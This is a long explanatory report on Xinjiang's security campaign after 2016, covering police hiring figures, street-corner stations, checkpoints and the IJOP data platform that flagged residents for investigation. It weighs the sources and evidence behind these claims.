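# Xinjiang's security campaign after 2016 and the prospect of near-total population control with AI

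## Xinjiang and the campaign that began in 2016

Xinjiang, a region in the far northwest of China, covers about a sixth of the country's territory and has some 26 million inhabitants. About 13 million of them are Turkic Muslims, mostly Uyghurs but also Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and several smaller peoples. In August 2016 a new regional leadership began a security campaign against these Muslim groups. Officials built police posts and checkpoints across the towns, collected biometric data, lodged government employees in family homes and, by the common estimate, interned about a million people without trial. Few governments in recent decades have come so close to near-total control, in which the state tries to observe nearly everything a population does and to act on what it learns before any opposition forms.

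The region borders eight countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Afghanistan. In the 1953 census, Uyghurs made up more than 75 per cent of its population and Han Chinese, China's majority ethnic group, made up 7 per cent. Today Uyghurs make up about 45 per cent and Han Chinese about 42 per cent. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), attributes the shift largely to Han migration, which government incentives encouraged.

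Beijing has economic reasons to want Xinjiang stable. *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports that in 2024 the region grew 92.3 per cent of China's cotton and mined 543 million tonnes of coal. That year 16,400 freight trains crossed Xinjiang on the rail line to Europe, and the overland part of Xi Jinping's Belt and Road programme of foreign trade and infrastructure depends on the region. Beijing also fears secession. Rebels in Xinjiang proclaimed an East Turkestan Republic in 1933 and another in 1944, and Chinese leaders have treated separatism there as a threat to the state ever since.

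In July 2009 riots between Uyghurs and Han in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed more than a hundred people. The violence later spread beyond Xinjiang. Attackers drove a car bomb into central Beijing in October 2013 and stabbed travellers at the railway station in Kunming, in the southwest, in March 2014. On 22 May 2014 a bombing at an Urumqi market left 43 people dead. That month the government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, and Zhang Chunxian, who as Party secretary was the region's most powerful official, called for a "people's war on terror". Police recruitment rose quickly, but the attacks continued for a time. In September 2015 a stabbing at a coal mine in southern Xinjiang killed about 50 people.

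### Tibet first, then Xinjiang

Zhang's successor, Chen Quanguo, brought a policing method he had used in Tibet. A former soldier from Henan province, he had run Tibet since August 2011, three years after riots there. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, and James Leibold, a specialist on Chinese ethnic policy, reconstructed what he did there in *Chen Quanguo*, published in China Brief in 2017. Within two months of arriving in Tibet, Chen introduced convenience police stations, small street-corner posts where staff watched a fixed zone day and night. A year later Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, had 161 of them, no more than 500 metres apart. By 2016 Tibet had over 700.

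The stations supported a wider scheme called grid management, which divides a town into small zones and gives each one staff who report on everyone in it. Beijing had tried it in 2004, and Chen made it denser and added manpower. Between the autumn of 2011 and 2016, Tibet advertised 12,313 policing jobs, more than four times as many as in the five years before. Many of the recruits were Tibetans, which Zenz and Leibold compare to the colonial practice of paying people from a subject population to watch the rest.

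Chen's police stations seemed to work. Of about 150 Tibetans who set themselves on fire in protest in those years, only eight did so inside the Tibet Autonomous Region, and none after 2012. The count comes from the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group with no reason to favour Chen. It does not prove that the police stations were the cause, but Chinese media praised him for keeping order while neighbouring Tibetan districts under other officials saw unrest, and his superiors concluded that his methods worked.

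Chen became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary on 29 August 2016. Within a year he had built the kind of security system that had taken him five years in Tibet, for a population seven times as large, and had advertised nearly 91,000 security jobs. The campaign peaked from 2017 to 2019, with mass detention in internment camps, which the government calls vocational education and training centres. OHCHR found that the emphasis then appeared to shift from the camps to long sentences in ordinary prisons.

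In December 2021 Ma Xingrui, an aerospace engineer who had governed the rich southern province of Guangdong, replaced Chen Quanguo as Xinjiang's Communist Party head. Beijing gave no reason, according to DW's *Beijing replaces Communist Party head in Xinjiang* (2021). Li's Brookings Institution profile *Ma Xingrui 马兴瑞* (2022) lists among Ma's measures fewer armed soldiers and police on the streets and a push to make Islam in Xinjiang more Chinese. In July 2025 the post went to Chen Xiaojiang, who came from the Party department that handles ethnic minorities and religion, according to The Standard's *China appoints ethnic affairs head as Xinjiang Communist Party chief*.

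### Beijing's account and the findings against it

The Chinese government describes all this as counterterrorism, deradicalization and development. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office, which speaks for the central government, sets "social stability and lasting peace and security" as the overall goal. It says that separatism breeds extremism and terrorism, and that the authorities have responded lawfully and taken the region "from chaos to stability". According to the office, they guard against a few terrorists while leaving the majority to work and study undisturbed. It describes deradicalization as guiding religion to fit "China's realities", and says that mosques and other places of worship now display the national flag and teach the constitution, and that schools teach in standard Chinese. Most of the white paper is about development. The office reports that the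 regional economy grew from 750 billion yuan in 2012 to over 2 trillion in 2024, and that more than three million rural people had left poverty by the end of 2020.

In the chapter on security, the office writes that the authorities have moved their focus "from the very end to the source", from responding to emergencies to preventing them. Critics would call this preventive repression, or action against people for what they might do. The chapter doesn't mention the internment camps. In 2018 the government told a UN committee that these centres were for people who had committed "minor offences", and a year later it devoted a white paper to defending them. In another white paper of 2019, it reported that since 2014 Xinjiang had arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished more than twice as many people, 30,645, for illegal religious activities.

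OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. The South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* quotes a letter in which China had urged Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner, not to release it. The office did not deny that there had been terrorist violence, but it criticised China's counterterrorism law and how officials used it. It found that the law rests on "vague, broad and open-ended concepts" that leave officials wide discretion and give detainees little chance of redress. In practice, the office found, this had led to large-scale arbitrary detention. It also judged allegations of torture in the camps credible, and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

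In August 2026, ten years after Chen's appointment, Human Rights Watch (2026) accused China of crimes against humanity, without the qualifier "may". It said that mass detention, surveillance and travel restrictions continue behind a public image of normality. It acknowledged that some camps appear to have closed, but said hundreds of thousands of Turkic Muslims are still in prison. Human Rights Watch campaigns for sanctions and import bans, so it is likely to put the case strongly. Few other sources of the same standing cover this period, because the UN office has published no substantive update on Xinjiang since 2022.

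### How anyone knows

China has never published a count of the people it interned. The figure of one million is an estimate that researchers converged on, as ChinaFile's *Where Did the One Million Figure for Detentions in Xinjiang's Camps Come From?* (2019) explains. Outsiders also cannot investigate freely. OHCHR sought access from 2018, sent Beijing a detailed request for data in March 2021 and got no formal response. Bachelet visited Xinjiang in 2022, but on terms agreed with the government. Most of what outsiders know comes from indirect evidence, some of it much more reliable than the rest.

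Some of the best evidence comes from budgets, job adverts and tenders, which officials write to get work done, not to persuade foreigners. Budgets give yearly totals for public security spending, which covers police, courts, prosecutors and prisons, but not how much went on cameras and how much on wages. Job adverts give more detail. Zenz and Leibold counted advertised posts, removing duplicates and excluding adverts for fewer than 50 positions. Their count overstates the number of people hired, because in a sample of assistant police intakes from 2017 the authorities filled only 63 per cent of places on average. But it also leaves out the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the secret service. The count is best read as a measure of intended hiring.

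Procurement records show another kind of intent. A tender proves that a police bureau wanted a system, though not that the system worked. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which Mishel Kondi, of the Center for Advanced Defense Studies in Washington, drew on more than 300,000 government and company records. Researchers found the records by searching for the security services' own jargon. Satellite images prove that a walled compound exists and show when builders enlarged it, but they cannot show who is inside, or why. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) uses such images to follow how the camps have changed.

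OHCHR interviewed 40 people at length, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or staff in Xinjiang's facilities since 2016. Its staff interviewed people they could reach, mostly remotely, so the sample was not random. Of the 40, 16 were Kazakhs, although Uyghurs are far more numerous in the region. Over a third had never told their story in public, which counts against the suspicion that activists had coached them. Two-thirds reported threats or reprisals, which suggests that many others kept silent.

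The most revealing and most disputed evidence comes from leaks. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables in 2019 and said they included an operations manual for the camps. The same year, *The New York Times* published the Xinjiang Papers, more than 400 pages of internal speeches and directives. The Xinjiang Police Files, tens of thousands of documents and photographs, followed in 2022. Zenz told DW that a hacker had taken them straight from police and camp computers. Beijing has consistently rejected such evidence. China's ambassador to Britain called the Xinjiang Papers "sheer, pure fabrication", and in the 2025 white paper the government still accuses Western countries of concocting "lies and absurd fallacies".

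Much of the argument has been about Zenz himself. He works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist think tank in Washington, and his critics regard him as a partisan who finds what his employer wants him to find. The objection has some force in the case of the Police Files. According to the foundation's *Xinjiang Police Files*, the foundation received the leak and its own senior fellow authenticated it, so the authentication was not independent of the foundation.

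Others can inspect his checks, however. Zenz (2022) published his analysis, *The Xinjiang Police Files*, in a peer-reviewed journal and gave the material to 14 news organisations, including ICIJ. In ChinaFile, for example, he explained how he checked a classified speech by a minister named Zhao. He admitted that he could not fully corroborate the transcript from open sources, but a summary on a local government website repeated key phrases from it, as did a speech that Chen Quanguo gave three days later. The website is the better check, because the text of Chen's speech came from the same leak. Zenz also argued that so many photographs would be hard to forge, a point that was stronger in 2022 than it would be now.

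OHCHR tested the leaked collections itself and judged a number of the documents "highly likely to be authentic". It could not verify others but found no sign that they were false. It did not use any of the documents as the sole source for a finding. The Diplomat (2022) argued that the UN report thereby gave outside research and many of the leaks the highest credence, which is more than the office claimed. The main facts of the campaign do not depend on Zenz's honesty or on any one leak, though exact figures for a single county or camp sometimes do.

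### Detecting, judging, enforcing

Any system of control involves three kinds of work: detecting what people do, judging whom to act against, and physically enforcing those judgments. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) opens with Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, encountering all three within a few seconds in the summer of 2019. At a checkpoint in a shopping mall, she put her identity card on a scanner and looked into a camera (detecting). An alarm went off, which means that an official or a rule in a database had already marked her as a person to stop (judging). Guards then pulled her aside (enforcing).

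Zhou had a way to get past the checkpoint, but she forgot to use it that day. Outside her own police precinct, she would say she had left her card at home, hold her head high and act like a rich Han student who could not be bothered with mall security. Without the card, getting through depended on whether a guard felt able to challenge her, so the system could fail however good the equipment was.

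The three kinds of work are not equally easy to expand. Once a city has cameras and a database, adding another name takes almost no extra resources. Judging is harder to expand, especially in preventive repression, where officials have no past offence to examine and must guess at a future one that the law barely defines. Enforcing requires guards whom the state must hire, pay and trust, and in Xinjiang it hired many of them from the population it distrusted.

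Calling Xinjiang a prototype implies that a government could copy its methods at scale and at a cost it could bear. The methods were transferred quickly once before, from Tibet to Xinjiang, but the man who designed them did this himself, in a second frontier region where police could identify most of their targets by ethnicity. China as a whole has more than fifty times Xinjiang's population, and most of its people are Han. Zenz and Leibold doubted as early as 2017 that even Xinjiang could sustain the cost. Software may since have made detection and some of the judging much cheaper, but the government would still have to pay the guards.

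## Police hiring, street-corner stations and checkpoints

Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs in Chen Quanguo's first twelve months in office, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years. Most of the new posts were for assistant police, who patrol, man checkpoints and inspect phones. They are contract staff with lower entry requirements than regular officers. Zenz and Leibold got these figures by counting job adverts, and their study is still the best evidence of how large the police force became.

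### What the job adverts show

Since 2006 the Xinjiang authorities have posted public-sector vacancies online to make hiring more transparent. The adverts list the number and type of posts and often the residence, ethnicity and schooling required of applicants. Zenz and Leibold (2017), in *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*, gathered adverts from hundreds of regional websites and sorted the jobs by year, place and rank. Many posts have identity numbers, which helped them remove duplicates, as they later explained in China Brief.

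Several totals are in circulation because Zenz and Leibold kept adding to their count. Their earlier total of nearly 91,000 covered only the period up to July 2017. The total of 100,680 comes from Zenz's written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018). The testimony reproduced parts of Zenz and Leibold's joint paper, *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), which was published in full in The China Quarterly, an academic journal.

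Xinjiang's police job adverts show that the region moved from recruiting a small, expensive strike force to recruiting large numbers of people to keep watch. After the 2009 riots it advertised 2,655 posts in special police units, which carry sub-machine guns and train hard. In 2012 it advertised for assistant police for the first time, with 955 posts, under a village policing scheme that put one regular officer in charge of up to three assistants. Under Chen, assistants made up 86 per cent of the advertised posts.

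In theory, assistant police have no enforcement powers, so they may check identity cards but not make arrests. Their work is mostly detection, and they call on others to enforce. In *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington advocacy group, Carrdus (2023) notes that their uniforms closely resemble those of regular officers, which helps them intimidate people. The special police and the People's Armed Police also patrol the streets, and both carry firearms.

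In 2012, about 71 per cent of the advertised jobs in small police sub-stations were in districts where Uyghurs made up at least 40 per cent of the population. In Chen's first year, only 35.5 per cent of all advertised security jobs were in such districts, less than the Uyghur share of the region's population. Chen was therefore expanding security across all of Xinjiang, including the mainly Han north, not just where officials expected trouble.

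Between January and September 2017, Xinjiang advertised 69,667 assistant police posts, or about 301 per 100,000 inhabitants, a far higher rate than in any other province Zenz and Leibold examined. Guangdong advertised 7.4 per 100,000, Fujian 7.5 and Zhejiang 3.5. Zenz and Leibold warn that such adverts are scattered and hard to collect, and they may well have missed more in provinces they knew less well. But they would have had to miss more than 97 per cent of Guangdong's adverts for its rate to match Xinjiang's.

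Zenz and Leibold estimated the size of the police force from job adverts, so they had to assume how many advertised posts officials filled and how long the recruits stayed.

### From adverts to 478 police per 100,000 people

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, so they began with a guess about 2007. They put the national force that year at 1.75 million. At the national average rate, Xinjiang would have had about 28,600 police, but the scholar Yitzhak Shichor had earlier judged that it had only 60 to 80 per cent of the average, and they settled on 75 per cent. They then added the recruits of the next ten years, assuming that officials had filled three-quarters of the posts they advertised, and subtracted 3 per cent a year for retirement, death and other departures.

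| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated police force in 2007 | 21,480 |
| Police posts advertised from 2008 to August 2017 | 140,039 |
| Recruits, if officials filled 75 per cent of these posts | 105,029 |
| Starting force plus recruits | 126,509 |
| Force in 2017, after departures | 112,886 |
| Police per 100,000 inhabitants | 478 |

About 73,000 of the recruits come from Chen's first year, so the result depends heavily on how many of those posts officials filled. If they filled 63 per cent, as in the 2017 sample, Xinjiang would have had about 430 police per 100,000 people. If they filled about 40 per cent, as in some 2017 intakes, it would have had about 330.

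The national figure of 212 per 100,000 doesn't match the estimate behind it. Zenz and Leibold estimated that China had 2.625 million police in 2017, when its population was about 1.39 billion, which makes 189 per 100,000. The published article appears to have kept the 212, since Carrdus cites it for both figures. Correcting the error would strengthen Zenz and Leibold's case, because Xinjiang would then have had 2.5 times the national rate instead of 2.3 times. A more serious doubt is that the 2.625 million is a projection from an estimate of 2 million uniformed police in 2011. If it leaves out many of the assistants whom other provinces already employed, the gap is smaller than it looks.

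Even on the lowest of these assumptions, Xinjiang had over one and a half times as many police per person as China as a whole. The often-repeated comparison with East Germany is less certain. Zenz thought Xinjiang had "very likely exceeded" the East German rate of 453 regular police per 100,000 people in 1989, but that is true only of the estimate of 478 for Xinjiang, not the estimate of 430. These figures exclude the secret police, who did much of the surveillance in East Germany.

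The count also excludes the People's Armed Police, whose inclusion could raise it a great deal. Estimates of their strength in Xinjiang run from 70,000 to 200,000. Carrdus considers the higher figure feasible, based on seven detachments of up to 30,000 troops each, the size of a provincial formation. But the same explainer elsewhere compares these detachments to army regiments, which are far smaller. The number of mobile detachments is clearer. Xinjiang has at least seven, while Beijing has four and most provinces have one.

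### A police post every few hundred metres

Most of the assistants went to work in or around convenience police stations. By March 2017 the authorities had built or renovated about 7,300 of them, roughly one for every 3,200 inhabitants. This estimate comes from a trade report about fitting the stations with heating and cooling equipment. It replaced a much looser one in Zenz and Leibold's first article, which described stations going up "in the tens of thousands". China Brief gives the density as 323 per 100,000 people, but the figure should be per million.

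In the centres of Kashgar and Urumqi, convenience police stations stood 300 to 500 metres apart. Most were bulletproof concrete buildings, some decorated in local ethnic styles. Staff kept umbrellas, basic medical equipment and phone chargers for the public, and local media praised the stations for "zero-distance service". Chinese police writers had studied the Japanese kōban, a neighbourhood police box, and similar posts existed in Wuhan from 2012. Zenz and Leibold regard the services as a way of making surveillance easier to accept. An internal notice supports their view. According to the Uyghur Tribunal's *The Xinjiang Papers* (2021), the authorities issued it on 29 June 2017 to set out how Xinjiang should respond to recent terrorist attacks in Britain. *Peering into China's Decision-Making*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises the notice as ordering officials to build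 convenience police stations to monitor everyday behaviour.

In Aksu, a prefecture in the west, each street-corner station had a quota of 20 to 30 people, depending on whether it had one, two or three floors. In Hotan prefecture, in the far south, 1,130 stations had six officers each, or 6,780 in total. They worked 12-hour shifts in groups of three, so each station always had three officers on duty to watch its zone, patrol it and deal with whoever came in. Elsewhere, patrol shifts often lasted 24 hours.

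The stations were intended in large part to allow a fast response. On an inspection tour in February 2017, Chen told station staff to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute. That month, three men with knives attacked people in Pishan County, in southern Xinjiang. Chinese media praised the stations for their quick response, but the stations' assistants were unarmed, and the attackers killed five bystanders before armed police shot them.

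Cameras could not replace people on the street. By 2016, Urumqi had over 160,000 cameras and 1,000 staff to watch them around the clock. If the staff worked three equal shifts, each person on duty had about 480 cameras, too many to follow at once. Staff could review recordings after an incident or respond to software alerts, but most footage went unseen. Zenz therefore thought that officials overstated how digital their policing was. Visitors in 2017 and early 2018 found large numbers of unarmed assistants doing the daily work of watching screens, walking patrols and checking identity cards and phones.

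### Getting past a checkpoint

Checkpoint staff inspected people's identity cards and often searched their phones for suspicious content. Some checkpoints had machines that scanned faces and phones. An academic who visited in April 2018 also saw checks on ordinary streets in the Uyghur quarters of Urumqi, Turpan and Kashgar, where unarmed Uyghur officers stopped Uyghur pedestrians and drivers to inspect their cards and phones. A Uyghur could therefore face several checks in one trip across town, some at fixed checkpoints and some by patrols.

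In southern Xinjiang, people needed a written permit to visit a relative in a nearby village, according to residents who spoke to Zenz and Leibold for China Brief. The authorities also sent Uyghurs who had moved away for work back to their home districts. Permits make a checkpoint much more powerful because an official has already decided who may travel, so the guard only has to ask for the permit rather than judge whether a traveller looks suspicious.

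Foreigners met these barriers too. A traveller interviewed for Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp* (2024) tried in 2019 to reach Upal, a small town near Kashgar where an 11th-century scholar is buried, but guards at the checkpoint said the road was closed. In Yarkand, a town further south, police would not let the traveller out of the railway station.

Residents told Zenz and Leibold that checkpoints had nearly doubled travel times. Shops and other businesses had to put metal detectors or even airport-style X-ray machines at their entrances, and some had to hire their own guards, so businesses paid for part of the government's checkpoint network. Some people told reporters that they welcomed the police. "It makes me feel safer," a shoe seller in Urumqi's main bazaar said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2017), adding that police came to check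 on the traders every day. The remark is weak evidence of what people thought, because a trader whom the police visit daily has good reason to praise them to a foreign journalist.

### Pay and the shortage of recruits

Assistant police had once been badly paid, but by 2017 the adverts offered an average of about 4,700 yuan a month before tax, roughly 700 US dollars at the time. That was 50 per cent more than the 3,133 yuan people earned in Xinjiang's small private businesses, and only 13 per cent below the average in public institutions and larger companies. The jobs came with pensions and medical insurance. More than a quarter offered the pay and benefits of a formal government post, and others allowed recruits to apply to the regular police after two or three years. Applicants usually needed only a middle or high school education.

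Assistants earned about the same all over Xinjiang, which made the job especially attractive in the poor south. In Kashgar prefecture disposable income averaged 11,273 yuan per person in 2016, while an assistant earned 56,400 yuan a year on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the job's advantage, because the income figure is an average over everyone, including children and the old. But few other jobs were available. Between 2014 and 2015 Xinjiang's larger private companies added only 38,000 jobs, fewer than half as many as the security posts Chen advertised in his first year.

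Even so, the authorities began to run short of recruits. They filled 86 per cent of the places in nine assistant police intakes from 2016, but only 63 per cent in twelve intakes from 2017. Urumqi filled 90 per cent of its convenience station posts in 2016, while similar intakes in other areas the next year filled only 38 to 41 per cent. The samples are small and cover different places, so part of the fall may be chance. But pay was rising as the share of places filled fell, so the authorities had probably already hired most of the willing candidates. Zenz and Leibold drew the same conclusion.

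Wages in Xinjiang were low, other jobs were scarce and the government was prepared to pay well, but within a year it was struggling to fill its police jobs. A richer province that wanted to copy the system would have to outbid many more employers.

### Uyghurs hired to police Uyghurs

Many of the new assistants were themselves Uyghur. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83.2 per cent of the people hired were Uyghurs. Zenz says this sample is not representative. Uyghurs are also the great majority in Kashgar, and some of the hiring took place before Chen arrived. Across Xinjiang, the adverts did not consistently favour Uyghurs, though some reserved places for minorities or gave them extra points in the written exam, which was in Chinese. Lists of successful applicants show that the police hired thousands of Uyghurs, and visitors reported many new minority officers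 in the south, often from the countryside.

Recruits had reasons beyond pay. Under Chen, villagers in the south could not easily get a permit to live or work in a town, and a police job was one way to leave their village. Some hoped that the uniform would protect them from persecution later. The government also benefited, because hiring gave wages to poor young people whom it regarded as a security risk and got local people to watch their neighbours.

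The arrangement put Uyghur officers under great strain. Much of their pay came as bonuses, which they lost if they missed their targets. They worked long hours of overtime, and informants described health problems and trouble at home. Several sources told Zenz that minority officers could not freely resign because superiors threatened to send them to a re-education camp. In early 2018, an assistant policeman from Kizilsu, a mainly Kyrgyz and Uyghur district, described such a threat when he asked for help on a Chinese legal advice website.

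One online post cannot show how common the threats were. But they fit the hiring figures, since a government that struggles to replace its guards has a motive to stop them leaving. The threats also affect how far the state could trust its police. An officer who took and keeps the job to avoid the camps will probably obey orders while the threat holds. But he has little reason to do more than that, and could easily leave a neighbour's phone unchecked.

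### Fewer checkpoints after 2019

Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that tourists were arriving in large numbers in mid-2019, but that armed police and frequent checkpoints remained. *China relaxes grip on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, seeks tourism boost*, an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, describes how by 2021 many checkpoints and police stations had gone, along with most of the razor wire around public buildings, the armoured vehicles and many of the surveillance cameras. Minders tailed the agency's reporters throughout their first trip, which was private, and the government hosted their second, according to Associated Press' *China eases grip on Xinjiang but fear remains*.

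Accounts by later visitors with very different sympathies suggest that checkpoints became less common. The traveller whom police had turned back on the road to Upal in 2019 took a taxi there without difficulty in 2023, and told Global Voices that the face scanners in parks and markets had also disappeared. In Fair Observer's *Cultural genocide the reality on the ground in Xinjiang*, a writer who disputes Western accounts of the region reports seeing no checkpoints during seven days in Kashgar, Aksu, Kuche and Urumqi. *"Seeing for myself" in Xinjiang* (Gabriel, 2026) describes a foreign blogger's solo train journey through the south in September 2026, with stops in Yarkand and Hotan. Visitors see less of villages than of stations and main streets. In 2021 the Associated Press found tighter control deep in the countryside, where a Han official told villagers to answer a reporter's questions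 by saying they knew nothing.

Accounts differ on what replaced the checkpoints. *After years of brutal repression*, a 2023 report by Australia's ABC News, found a vast network of facial-recognition cameras, whereas the Associated Press had seen bare poles where cameras once hung. Both may be right, since the authorities could have replaced older cameras with better ones or removed cameras from only some streets. Some checks remained in 2023, when police at Yarkand station registered a traveller getting off the train.

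Controls on longer journeys lasted, and they need far fewer guards than a checkpoint on every road. In 2021 many Uyghurs could not leave Xinjiang, and those who lived elsewhere in China had to report regularly to the local police. The authorities have since let some Uyghurs go abroad, years after confiscating passports. AsiaNews' *China bans Uyghurs from 'sensitive' Muslim-majority countries* reports that one man's relative told Human Rights Watch that officials questioned him on his return about whom he had met and what he had said. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that severe restrictions on foreign travel were still in force. Officials can control these trips by deciding who gets a passport and questioning travellers when they return, so the police need not watch the route.

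The number of police still in Xinjiang is unknown. In 2024, the state-run Beijing Review's *Glimpse into the daily work and life of police officers in Xinjiang* still showed officers at village and border posts, but those posts are not the street-corner stations. When Carrdus surveyed Xinjiang's security forces in December 2023, the best available count was still the one from 2017. Fewer guards on the street could mean that the government dismissed its assistants, moved them to work that visitors do not see, or stopped replacing those who left. Dismissing assistants or not replacing them would save a great deal of money, while moving them would save almost none.

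## The data platform that flagged people for investigation

Guards at Xinjiang's checkpoints stopped some people because of alerts from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data about people from many sources and flags some of them for investigation. The system also directed officials to question people at home, and it produced lists from which officials chose whom to intern. It came closer than any other part of the campaign to automating judgments about people, though humans made more of those judgments than its reputation suggests.

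Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018) first described the platform, using tenders that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. Human Rights Watch then came across the platform's mobile app, which anyone could download at the time. Working with Cure53, a security company in Berlin, it reverse-engineered the app, read the source code of a version from November 2017 and rebuilt many of the screens that officers saw. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) presents the findings.

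The app is very probably genuine. Maya Wang, who led the research, explains in Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* that its digital certificate matched that of another app by the same developer, which belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. A person who knew the app also recognised the screens. But the researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see only what officers received and entered. They had to infer the rest, and described the central system as "largely a black box".

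### What went in

The platform collected data from surveillance equipment and ordinary commerce. Cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, supplied sightings. Wifi sniffers recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supplied records of who had passed through, and some had "data doors" that also collected the serial numbers of people's phones without the owners' knowledge. Schools and housing compounds sent in their visitor records.

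From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform could compare the person at the pump with the registered owner of the car. Second-hand car markets uploaded the papers of buyers and sellers. The platform also received data on electricity use and parcel deliveries, though Wang could not establish how. National identity card numbers linked all these records.

Officials entered much of the other data by hand. They recorded a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, political affiliation, religious status and activities abroad. Separate apps for home visits and for migrant workers sent data to the same system, according to local government reports. This helps explain why officials visiting Muslim families asked odd questions, such as whether they owned exercise equipment.

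The platform may not have reached beyond Xinjiang. When officers looked into why an identity card had stopped appearing in the records, one of the reasons they could choose was that its owner had left the region. They would probably not have needed to report this if the platform had been linked to police databases in other provinces.

### From an alert to a knock on the door

Much of the platform appeared to work by simple "if a, then b" rules, which any ordinary database can apply. For instance, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, an officer had to investigate.

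The handling of electricity use illustrates the whole process. When a household used an "unusual" amount (the threshold is unknown), the platform sent an alert to an officer's phone with the dates and the meter reading. The officer went to find out the reason and chose one from a menu. The options included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with "no reasonable domestic use", and no explanation. Finally, the officer had to state whether the police should investigate in depth, and why.

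Such tasks appeared in the app as "investigative missions", and most followed this pattern. The platform sent officers to investigate people whose phones were no longer in use, who had moved away from their registered address or who had stayed abroad "too long". It also sent them to investigate these people's relatives, and even the relatives of people who had got a new phone number.

A mission often produced more data than it used. Officers might have to enter a person's bank account, vehicles and family members, and record whether the person used any of 51 internet tools that the police considered suspicious. The list published by Human Rights Watch (2019) includes WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype and iMessage, which comes with every iPhone. One woman living abroad said that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone when he returned to Xinjiang. He told them it had come with the phone,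 and she sent a receipt to prove it, but officials took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

The process was shorter at checkpoints. When a card, face or phone matched an entry in the system, the app could instruct the officer to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

The platform also monitored the officials. It logged an officer's location with every submission and scored officials on the tasks they completed, so that their superiors could see who was falling behind.

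### The 36 types of suspect

When officials collected data from people on the street, in a camp or registering to go abroad, they had to say whether each person belonged to one of 36 types. Human Rights Watch published the full list, which falls roughly into seven groups.

| Group | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and moving house | 7 | Returned from abroad; moved into or out of the area; sold everything and left for no apparent reason |
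| Everyday behaviour | 7 | Gave up using a smartphone; avoided the neighbours and the front door; used too much electricity |
| Past punishment and police records | 6 | Had been in a camp; had a relative whom a court had sentenced to death |
| Gaps and mismatches in the data | 6 | Used a car registered to someone else; electricity meter number missing from the home-visit form |
| Religion | 5 | Preached without permission; went to Mecca without permission; collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
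| Connections | 4 | Had links to someone abroad, on the run or under special watch |
| Other | 1 | |

Only one type, people who know welding and how to make explosives, directly concerns the means of violence. Some of the others could apply to almost anyone. An official could put a household under suspicion just by forgetting to write down a meter number. Having been in a camp was also a reason for attention, so people remained suspect after their release.

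Most of the types do not mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform appears to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, including Han Chinese. But officials did not apply it evenly. According to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), administrators often graded people on a 100-point scale and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

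### How much of the judging was automatic

A clerk could have worked out a person's score on the 100-point scale on paper, without machine learning. Kang's investigation for the Associated Press drew on leaked emails, a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. They said the software gave people tags such as "studied abroad" or "went on pilgrimage", and administrators then questioned those people, calculated the scores and decided whom to detain.

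Machine learning clearly helped to detect people by recognising their faces, but it is uncertain how far the central system went beyond fixed rules in judging them. In 2017 CETC and the police opened a laboratory in Urumqi to study patterns in people's daily lives, so they intended to go further. Darren Byler, an American anthropologist, saw signs of growing automation in a leaked database of the Urumqi police. One report in it records 935 face checks in a week in April 2018, but these were spread across 40 convenience police stations, or about three a day for each station.

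China's constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. Police and other administrative officials alone decided whom to send to the camps, and Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part.

Officers were under heavy pressure to agree with the software. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in Urumqi, described visiting a district office in May 2017, where a young official showed her a program with a button marked "Push Alert". When the official clicked it, the screen filled with names, and the official told Sidik that the police would detain and interrogate these people. Sidik and five former officers and administrators also said officials had to meet arrest quotas.

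Disagreeing with the platform was dangerous. A former civil servant told Kang about a young policeman who had forced many people into the camps until the system flagged him too, and his colleagues came to arrest him. In *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019), Rian Thum, a historian of the Uyghurs, told the Los Angeles Times that there was nowhere else in the world where a computer could send a person to an internment camp. Taken literally, his claim goes beyond the evidence, which shows that officials made the decisions. But officials had quotas to fill and risked detention for being too lenient, so they had little reason to overrule the platform's lists.

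### What happened to the people it flagged

The best figures come from the China Cables, which include four short bulletins on the platform's daily use. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the papers matched the official templates completely. China's government dismissed them, like the other leaks, as fabricated, according to ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App*.

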